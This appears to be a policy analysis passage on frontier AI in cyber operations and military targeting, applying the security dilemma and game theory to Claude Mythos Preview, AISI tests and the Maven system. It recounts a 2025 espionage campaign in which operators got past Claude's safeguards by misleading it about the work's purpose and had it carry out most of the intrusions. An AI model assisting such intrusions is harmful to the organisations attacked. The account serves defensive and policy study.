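# Frontier AI in cyber operations, intelligence and military planning, and its effect on restraint between states

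## Racing, restraint and the dual-use problem

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies develop these models largely for civilian customers, who use them to write software, summarize documents and answer questions. Armed forces are now trying the same models on their own work, which makes frontier AI dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), an analysis by an OpenAI employee, lists offensive cyber operations, intelligence and surveillance, and military planning among the uses that states have begun to explore.

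In cyber operations, a model can search software for security flaws and write code that repairs or exploits them. In intelligence analysis, it can sort and summarize more reports, images and messages than a staff of analysts could. In military planning, it can draft and compare courses of action, which are complete options for carrying out a mission. A model can be part of a decision-support system, which is software that gathers data and proposes options while a person formally decides.

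For each of these uses, a government can choose restraint or racing. Restraint means that a state holds back from developing or using a capability, alone or by agreement. Racing means that a state develops or deploys a capability faster than it otherwise would because it fears a rival will get ahead. An army that buys planning software to save staff time is modernizing rather than racing, since it would keep buying even if every rival stopped.

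Analysts disagree about whether an AI arms race exists. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports the defense analyst Paul Scharre's argument that it does not. He describes AI as a diffuse, general-purpose technology that nobody can count like weapons, and says growth in military spending on it is far below the abnormal rates that mark real arms races. He sees something closer to an ordinary security dilemma.

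### The security dilemma

The standard account of that dilemma is the political scientist Robert Jervis's article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No authority above states can make and enforce law between them, so each must protect itself. Many of the steps a state can take to do so make other states less safe, and it rarely has one that would alarm only a potential attacker. The others respond in kind, and the first state may end up no safer than before, or less safe.

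Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a powerful navy, Britain saw it as an offensive weapon aimed at Britain and often overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were.

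Leaders who overlook the security dilemma tend to read a rival's reaction as proof of hostile intent. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, assured a Senate committee that the NATO treaty threatened only aggressors, which implied that any state objecting to it had aggressive aims. Leaders can also make the opposite mistake. British governments in the 1930s treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances, and their conciliation, in Jervis's judgment, helped destroy Europe. The security dilemma is not by itself a reason for restraint, because the right policy depends on whether the rival is frightened or ambitious, and the evidence often fits both.

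The severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is the offense-defense balance, or how easy it is to attack compared with defending, given the technology of the time. Jervis splits it into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If less, an arms buildup tends to die down, because each side can restore its safety with a smaller addition than the one that alarmed it. The second is whether, with the forces already in hand, it is better to strike first or to wait. If striking first is better, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted.

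Beliefs about the offense-defense balance matter as much as the balance itself. Before 1914, European leaders expected attackers to win quickly, as Prussia had in Bismarck's wars. They therefore sought allies in advance, reacted sharply to each other's military budgets and felt strong pressure to move first once war seemed likely. In fact, trenches and machine guns already favored the defense overwhelmingly, as became clear once the war began.

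The other variable is whether an observer can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. Fortresses cannot occupy a neighbor's land, so a state that relies on them reassures its neighbors. Much equipment is more ambiguous. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. When observers can tell the two postures apart, peaceful states can recognize each other, an aggressor's arms purchases give warning, and governments have an obvious agreement to pursue, a ban on the weapons most useful for attack. Jervis combines the two variables to describe four possible worlds.

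| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive postures** | The most dangerous world: arms races are likely and striking first is tempting | The security dilemma operates, but states can often be secure at the same time |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; preparations for it give warning | The safest world: states can protect themselves without threatening others |

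He thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the top-left world, and that most periods of history resembled the top-right one.

In cyber operations, the question about money is whether a dollar spent finding and fixing flaws offsets a dollar spent finding and using them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly defines the offense-defense balance as the comparative investment each side needs to win. The paper warns that a balance favoring defenders who invest does not help an organization that doesn't. A tool that favors defense in principle may therefore help attackers more, at least while defenders are slow to adopt it.

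The second variable is less encouraging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that software for detecting vulnerabilities can help a defender patch them and an attacker exploit them. Jervis's best clue to a weapon's purpose was its mobility, but an AI model has no mobility to inspect. AI for finding software flaws therefore belongs in the top row of the table, but evidence is needed to decide which column it belongs in.

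### What dual use adds

Jervis asked whether weapons served attack or defense. With a dual-use technology, an observer must first work out whether it has any military purpose. Arms control specialists use "distinguishability" to mean how easily military use can be told from civilian use. They pair it with "integration", which is how widely a state's armed forces and economy use the technology.

General-purpose models make the judgment hard because switching them from one domain to another takes little effort. Hickey finds this ambiguity at each stage of a model's development. Computing power that a state sets aside for climate modeling can also run simulations for military planning. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis could be adapted to sort casualties on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could be turned to intelligence analysis. Open-weight models, whose developers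 publish the trained parameters, add to the difficulty because anyone with the hardware can run them. But Hickey allows that models that sift large amounts of information may also help a state work out what its rival is doing.

*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) argues that foreign governments judge a country's technology partly by its institutions. If private firms are subordinate to the state, or if civilian and military industry are closely interwoven, other governments have less reason to believe that a civilian product will stay civilian. Kot traces American export policy toward China since the 1990s and finds that controls broadened as American officials lost confidence in the distinction between civilian and military technology. The study covers only one pair of countries, as Kot acknowledges. But it explains what a purely technical analysis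 would miss, which is why the same model can alarm a government when one country has it and not when another does.

Even a state that knew its rival's purposes would have to estimate AI's military value. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) distinguished uncertainty about how armies would use AI from uncertainty about how powerful it would become. He illustrated the first with the 1930s, when every major power knew roughly what aircraft and mechanized artillery could do, but nobody knew how they would work together in battle until Germany overran Poland and France. Eight years later, the second uncertainty remains. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that AI can't be counted the way planes or missiles can, and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can therefore draw different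 conclusions from the same evidence about which of them is ahead.

### Four payoffs and a threshold

A simple game can show how these uncertainties affect a state's decision. Two states each choose to restrain or to race without knowing the other's choice. Each state faces four possible outcomes, which game theorists label with the letters below. The payoff for an outcome represents everything the government cares about in it, including safety, money and influence.

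| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state restrains** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **The state races** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing both when its rival holds back (T is above R) and when its rival races (P is above S). Racing is therefore a dominant strategy. Both states race and receive P, although both would have preferred R, the payoff for mutual restraint. The argument that "if we don't build it, they will" has this structure, as the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains before disputing the argument.

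In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation (R) is better than defecting while the other side cooperates (T), but mutual defection (P) is still better than cooperating alone (S). The name comes from a story in Rousseau. Hunters who all keep to their posts will catch a stag, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, so he leaves his post only if he suspects that someone else is about to leave. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one in which everybody cooperates and one in which nobody does, and which one occurs depends on whether the hunters trust each other.

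The amount of trust needed follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability, in the state's own estimate, that its rival will restrain. If the state restrains, it can expect pR + (1 − p)S on average. If it races, it can expect pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is at least as good when

pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

On the left is what the state gains by matching a rival's restraint, weighted by the chance that the rival does restrain. On the right is what it loses by restraining alone, weighted by the chance that the rival races. Solving for p gives the threshold:

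p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The numbers in the following table are illustrative and do not measure any real state. Only the relative sizes of the differences between them matter, so multiplying every payoff by ten would not change the thresholds.

| Case | R | T | P | S | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Falling behind is worse | 5 | 4 | 2 | −4 | 0.86 |
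| Racing alone wins a larger prize | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
| A mutual race is worse | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mutual restraint is worth more | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |

A government that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 75 percent restrains in the starting case. When falling behind becomes more harmful, it races, although its estimate of the rival has not changed and it would still like mutual restraint best. Better monitoring could lead it to restrain again by raising that estimate, p, above 0.86. Monitoring would not help in the third case, where the payoff from racing against a restrained rival (T = 6) exceeds the payoff from mutual restraint (R = 5), turning the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. A state would then race even if it knew its rival was holding back.

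The two changes therefore call for different remedies. A fall in S raises the threshold toward 1 but never past it, so verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, can in principle still work. When T rises above R, somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by penalizing a state that breaks out. Repetition can also change them. If the states expect to face the same choice repeatedly, a state that races now risks losing its rival's cooperation later, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may come to resemble a stag hunt. Repetition doesn't help if one side expects a single round of racing to settle the contest for good.

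If a mutual race is the worst outcome for each state (P below S, with T still above R), the game is chicken. Each state would back down if it were sure the other would race, so each tries to look committed to racing. If both states prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint (P above R), the game is a deadlock and they have no bargain to make. The single-round payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) form a deadlock only when the risk of a disaster is left out.

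Researchers disagree about which game-theory model fits a race to the most advanced AI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon describe it as a prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that it is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues find that the answer depends on how large the winner's advantage is and how much harm losing control of the technology would cause.

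### From the game to the cases

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited, the S in the table, was the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign. He recalled the American debate over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed mainly about S. Opponents believed the United States had enough of a margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters believed a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain.

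A state can therefore benefit from its rival's safety. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened shelters. Soviet leaders who did not fear losing their missiles to a surprise attack would have less reason to act first, and the United States could then be more confident of their restraint. In terms of the game, raising the rival's S lowers the rival's threshold, which gives the state grounds for a higher p. However, the state loses some of its power to coerce the rival.

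The game treats a government as one decision-maker with settled preferences, offers two choices where real policy has many, and gives no way to measure a payoff. The two states' payoffs can also differ, so a leader and a laggard may have quite different thresholds, and mutual restraint has to satisfy both. The game is still useful because it makes claims about military advantage specific enough to check. A cyber tool that could cripple a rival before it had time to respond would raise T for the attacker and lower S for the victim. If the same tool let defenders fix their flaws first, S would rise instead. Faster targeting might raise T by increasing the gain from racing alone, or it might mostly lower P by making a mutual race more dangerous. A planning aid that gave commanders bad advice could also lower P while adding little to T. For each military or cyber use of frontier AI, analysts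 need to ask which of the four payoffs it changes and whether the change is large enough to move a state across its threshold.

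## Cyber operations: Claude Mythos Preview and the models that followed

In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its tool for programmers. The company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), blamed a group that Anthropic believed, with high confidence, was backed by the Chinese state. The group had tried to break into about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic labeled the group GTG-1002 and called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack that ran mostly without human intervention. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that China does not support hacking.

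By Anthropic's account, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Human operators picked the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. They got past Claude's safeguards by misleading it about the purpose of the work. Claude also mistakenly reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its output.

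The percentage measures the amount of work, not its difficulty. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the hardest part was building the software that gave Claude its tasks, which people did. People also reviewed the model's results before letting it continue. Klein thought the same campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. By his account, AI let a few skilled people do the work of a larger team, but the attack still needed them.

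Some outside experts thought even this was more than Anthropic had shown. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the company had published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders check its story, and said existing tools could already do what it described. Klein answered that Anthropic had shared such traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited the company with disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had really sped up. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, said the case looked more like advanced automation than true autonomy. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed in the same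 article that the attacks themselves were trivial, but thought the critics had missed that the model largely coordinated them, which was new.

The public evidence against China is circumstantial. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, a list of targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security, and work that stopped on weekends and apparently for a Chinese holiday. He said he could not disclose everything. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's closely watched model when they had models of their own, and she wondered whether they wanted to be noticed. If Anthropic's attribution is right, a state that trails in building models can still use the leader's, though the leader can then watch what it does with them.

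### Why Anthropic held Mythos Preview back

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was 16 years old and was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Without human steering, the model found nearly all of the flaws that the company described.

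Anthropic attributes this to the model's skill at programming and reasoning. Finding a security flaw takes the same steps as finding an ordinary bug. In both cases, a person reads someone else's code, works out what it will do with input its author never expected, guesses where it goes wrong and runs it to find out. The work differs only at the end, when the programmer writes a repair and the attacker writes a program to exploit the flaw, which also takes programming skill.

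The capability was therefore no great surprise. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, pointed out that programming scores had roughly followed a forecast from early 2025. In a 2024 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, an AI agent had already found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a common database program. A government that wants better programming models for its economy will also get better cyber tools, whether or not it is racing, and a rival cannot tell from outside which it wanted. A state that restrained development would give up a civilian product, so restraint on access and use is easier to accept.

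Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. Its researchers were more worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and join them together from beginning to end than by its ability to find flaws (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). A draft announcement that leaked before the launch warned of coming models whose attacks would far outpace the efforts of defenders (quoted in Platformer, *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*).

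Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, its controlled-access program, to give defenders a head start. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

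Access has widened since then. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organizations would join. On October 6 the company opened a three-tier program through which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer blocks on cyber work. OpenAI has also begun to restrict access to its models' cyber capabilities. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its safety rules. OpenAI both set that threshold and judged that the model had reached it. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber functions.

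### What the British tests measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023, independently evaluated Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* begins with short exercises in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden marker. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

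A longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps across all of them. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from two months earlier, averaged 16.

AISI soon received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance alone could account for the difference between three and six. GPT-5.5's result matters more for the question of racing, because it put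 a second company at about the level of the first Mythos version within weeks. The improvement in Mythos Preview also matters for verification, because Anthropic made it without releasing a new model. An inspector who had tested the April version would already have had an outdated picture.

AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving. It rates each task in a set of narrower exercises by the time a human expert would need, then finds the longest tasks that a model can complete at least 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

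These estimates are least certain for the newest models. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few people on them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI cannot use the set to find the model's limit. AISI also caps the amount of text a model may process on each task, which makes models comparable over time but understates what the latest ones can do.

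The simulated networks, however, are easier to attack than many real ones. AISI starts the model with access to the network, no defender is looking for it, common defensive tools are missing, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alert. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended systems. A government would need to know that to judge whether AI would let it disable a rival's military networks. The tests are good evidence that routine intrusions will become cheaper, but weak evidence for the large rise in T, the payoff from racing alone, that a crippling cyber weapon would bring.

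### Scanning is fast and patching is slow

In cyber operations, the answer to Jervis's question about money depends on what each side has to do. Both sides have to find the flaw. An attacker then has to turn it into a working attack, while a defender has to write a repair and install it on every machine that runs the software. Frontier AI has made flaws much cheaper to find and attacks cheaper to build. The offense-defense balance now depends largely on whether the cost of writing and installing repairs falls as quickly.

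Defenders are doing well where one organization owns the code and has staff to fix it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that business customers using a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Microsoft's July 2026 security update covered 622 flaws, and CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that the previous record, set a month earlier, was 206. These repairs last, because once users have installed one, every attacker who knew about the flaw has to find another.

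Open-source software is a harder case because volunteers often maintain it. By May 22, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 flaws in 281 projects across all severity levels, with 97 known patches. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic's explanations for the low number of patches were partly reassuring, as the customary 90 days for a repair had barely begun and its count misses some patches. But it also conceded that it was adding work to an already overloaded system.

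The backlog remained in late summer. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on flaws and the attacks that use them, counted 26,153 findings after nearly five months. About a tenth had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, but its dashboard showed 421 patches, which Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger's 202. He also found that Claude tended to rate findings as more serious than maintainers did. Among findings that both had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. The raw count of findings therefore overstates both the danger and the achievement.

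Users must also install a fix before it protects them. Tenable, a security company, citing Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, says organizations are taking longer to patch flaws that attackers already use. Cisco Talos (2026) reported that, halfway through the year, 46 percent of the flaws under active attack dated from 2025 or earlier. Attackers don't need a model like Mythos Preview to get into a neglected system through an old, well-known flaw, but with one they can go after many more such systems at once.

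The number of attacks so far shows little sign that AI has tipped the balance toward attackers. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with the help of AI. That is 1.3 percent, about the same as for all flaws published in the period. The number of published flaws grew by 45 percent over the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to be using grew by 10 percent. However, the median time between a flaw's publication and its confirmed use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

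The comparison of rates offers limited reassurance, because the 1,061 flaws had all been disclosed, and a state's hackers would keep quiet about any they found with AI. If those flaws came to light, it would be through attacks that began on or before the day the flaw was published. The share of such attacks fell from 29 percent to 23 percent, which is mild evidence against a hidden surge, although careful spies can go unnoticed for years. CyberScoop also reports that the main AI tools for finding flaws came out in April and May, so they were in use for only part of the half-year.

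Defenders will probably gain the advantage over time, provided they use that time well. Anthropic expects software to become much safer eventually, but it expects more danger in the interim, while people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. Garrity, who thinks the company has oversold the threat, also expects access to better models to help defenders more than attackers. They disagree mostly about how bad the interim will be, which depends on things such as how many volunteers a software project has and whether a hospital installs its updates.

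The interim could still matter a great deal between states because of Jervis's other question, whether it is better to strike first or to wait. A state that knows of a secret flaw in a rival's network may lose the use of it the next time the rival scans for flaws. As scanning improves, the state has more reason to use the flaw early in a crisis. This pressure should ease as fewer old flaws remain.

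### How restricted access looks from outside

Project Glasswing was an act of restraint by a company, but it did not treat all countries alike. None of its launch partners was Chinese. Anthropic said in its announcement that the new cyber capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI, and that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive uses with American officials.

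China gains something from the program, because Chinese companies also run Linux and other open-source software and can install the same repairs. The United States may benefit if its rival feels safer, as with the hardened Soviet missile shelters. But an official in Beijing would also notice that an American company knows of more than 20,000 possible flaws that it has not yet reported to anyone who could fix them. Many will turn out to be minor or mistaken. The official cannot check whether any of the others have reached an American intelligence agency, and the suspicion could affect Chinese policy even if none have. This is an ordinary security dilemma, in which a defensive program looks like a stockpile to outsiders.

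American agencies prepared for such models to become common. A CISA directive, as Garrity summarizes it, recommends patching especially dangerous flaws within as little as three days. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that AI was making cyber threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that governments no longer believed they could reserve these capabilities for well-meaning users. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think tank IAPS, had already urged policymakers to treat the models as a national security risk. The same concerns about Mythos helped prompt talks between Washington and Beijing. Meanwhile, Chinese developers were publishing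 capable models of their own.

### How long a lead lasts

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how far two open-weight models from Chinese developers, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, lagged behind the leading closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. AISI gave both groups the same cyber tests and measured the lag as the time from the release of a closed model to the release of the open-weight model that matched it. The lag was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models that AISI had tested through most of 2025.

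The range reflects some differences between the tests. On the narrower exercises, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the exercises, a lag of five months, but on the simulated network it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyber work even when it was new. Seven months therefore understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on long attacks. AISI gives the simulated-network results less weight because it has few such networks.

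Differences in price further reduce the value of a lead. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of the Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who does not mind failing often could make about seventy attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Claude. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests. Once a developer has published a model's weights (its trained parameters), it cannot withdraw them or see what anyone does with them.

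AISI's results support the conclusion that restricting access gives defenders some extra months. That is more modest than Uren's argument in June that open-weight models made the whole debate about access to Mythos moot. Neither of the two Chinese models matched Mythos Preview, and AISI cautions that their progress does not show whether later ones will repeat Mythos Preview's jump. Aspen Digital reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but still fell well below the newest closed models in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If no open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview by early November 2026, seven months after its announcement, the lag for the largest advances is longer than AISI's estimate.

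The size of a lead also depends on the speed of progress. If the length of task that a leading model can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a developer that is L months ahead can handle tasks 2^(L/4.7) times as long. A lead of 4 to 7 months then means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. At the slower pace that AISI estimated in November 2025, a doubling every 8 months, the earlier lag of 6 to 10 months meant tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long. On those figures, the lead is now fewer months, but the gap in task length has not shrunk. If progress was already at the faster pace in 2025, the earlier gap was a factor of 2.4 to 4.4 and has since shrunk. The available estimates are not enough to tell which pace applied in 2025.

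A release date is also an imperfect sign of what a country can do. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview for weeks before announcing it, and a Chinese developer could also hold back its best model. AISI's comparison covers models that anyone can download, which matter most for criminals and small states. The gap between the American and Chinese governments may be larger or smaller than it suggests.

Two kinds of copying can shorten a lead. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one and gains some of the stronger model's skill without repeating the research. In weight theft, a thief who copies the file of parameters has the model itself and needs only the hardware to run it. The lag AISI reports does not show how much of the catching up came from copying and how much from the developers' own work.

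Restricting access to a model helps prevent distillation but not theft of its weights. A developer needs a great many answers to distill a model, and cannot easily collect them if only vetted organizations may use it, but a thief can take the weights without an account. Keeping a model private may even make its weights more worth stealing, because there is no other way to get it. The draft about Mythos Preview leaked through human error and a badly configured publishing system. The leak shows that a company can regard its work as a matter of national security and still make ordinary mistakes, though it is not evidence of how well Anthropic guards its weights. A state that plans on a six-month lead has to allow for the chance that a theft will end that lead in a day.

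### What a short lead does to the motive to race

A short lead makes racing less attractive in one way. If the rival will have the same capability within half a year, a state gains little by winning the race and loses little by falling behind. In the game of restraint and racing, T falls and S, the payoff from restraining alone, rises. Both changes mean a state needs less trust before it restrains. The numbers below are again illustrative and use the same starting case as before.

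| Case | R | T | P | S | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| The lead fades and leaves little behind | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| The lead fades, but others already have the capability | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The lead fades, but the damage lasts | 5 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 0.75 |

Open-weight models explain the third row. Two states that agree to hold back cannot recall models that developers have already published, so their agreement does less to limit who has the capability. This lowers R, the reward for mutual restraint. A government might still hold back, but it would want more confidence in its rival's restraint than if they had agreed early enough to keep the capability scarce.

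The best argument for racing even for a short lead is in the last row. A brief lead in cyber tools can have lasting effects. The theft of a design can't be undone, and an intruder may be able to stay in a network after the flaw that let him in is fixed. Anthropic says the hackers of 2025 used Claude to create backdoors in the systems they had entered. A state with a six-month lead might do the same in a rival's power grid or military networks, or sabotage its AI projects. If governments expect this, even a four-month lead is worth racing for, and a leader with so small a margin would find it hard to pause on its own.

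Public evidence for that last case is thin so far. The 2025 campaign got into a handful of about thirty targets, AISI has not shown that any model can beat an alert defender, and the number of known attacks has grown far more slowly than the number of known flaws. A large state could survive damage on this scale, so by Jervis's reasoning it should be able to wait and see what its rival does. While it waits, it can spend money on patching its own systems, which raises its S whether or not the rival restrains itself. A government would have better grounds for racing if tests against active defenders showed that a new model could get into well-protected networks and stay there, and AISI is now building such tests.

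## Intelligence and targeting: the Maven Smart System in the Iran war

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began an air and missile campaign against Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They relied on the Maven Smart System, decision-support software that Palantir develops for the Pentagon, to choose targets and assign weapons to them. Maven also gave its users access to Claude, Anthropic's language model, so the war offers some evidence of what a frontier model adds to a military that already has a lot of other software.

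Maven existed for years before it had a language model. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage that nobody had time to watch, using computer vision, software that recognizes objects in images. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks.

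### From sensor data to a strike

The most detailed public description of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

Maven first puts data from many sources on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, and the number has grown since. Drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents used to arrive in incompatible formats, so analysts had to switch between systems and sometimes compare printouts from terminals in different places.

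Computer-vision models then search satellite and drone video for objects such as vehicles, and Maven draws a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst has to confirm or correct each label. This check matters because the models make many mistakes. In 2024 Maven's algorithms reportedly recognized a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026).

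When the user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare how soon each could strike, how far it would travel and how much fuel it would need, then order the strike from the same screen. Afterwards, the user checks the result through the same video feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that this work had once taken eight or nine systems, with people moving each detection between them by hand.

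That sequence applies to a target that a sensor has just detected. Targets for the opening of a war go through a slower process, which Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes with the help of Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of places that must not be struck, such as schools. Specialists match munitions to targets, a lawyer advises the commander, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders. Maven speeds up parts of this process too, but the process starts with database entries that may be years old and out of date.

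### What the language model adds

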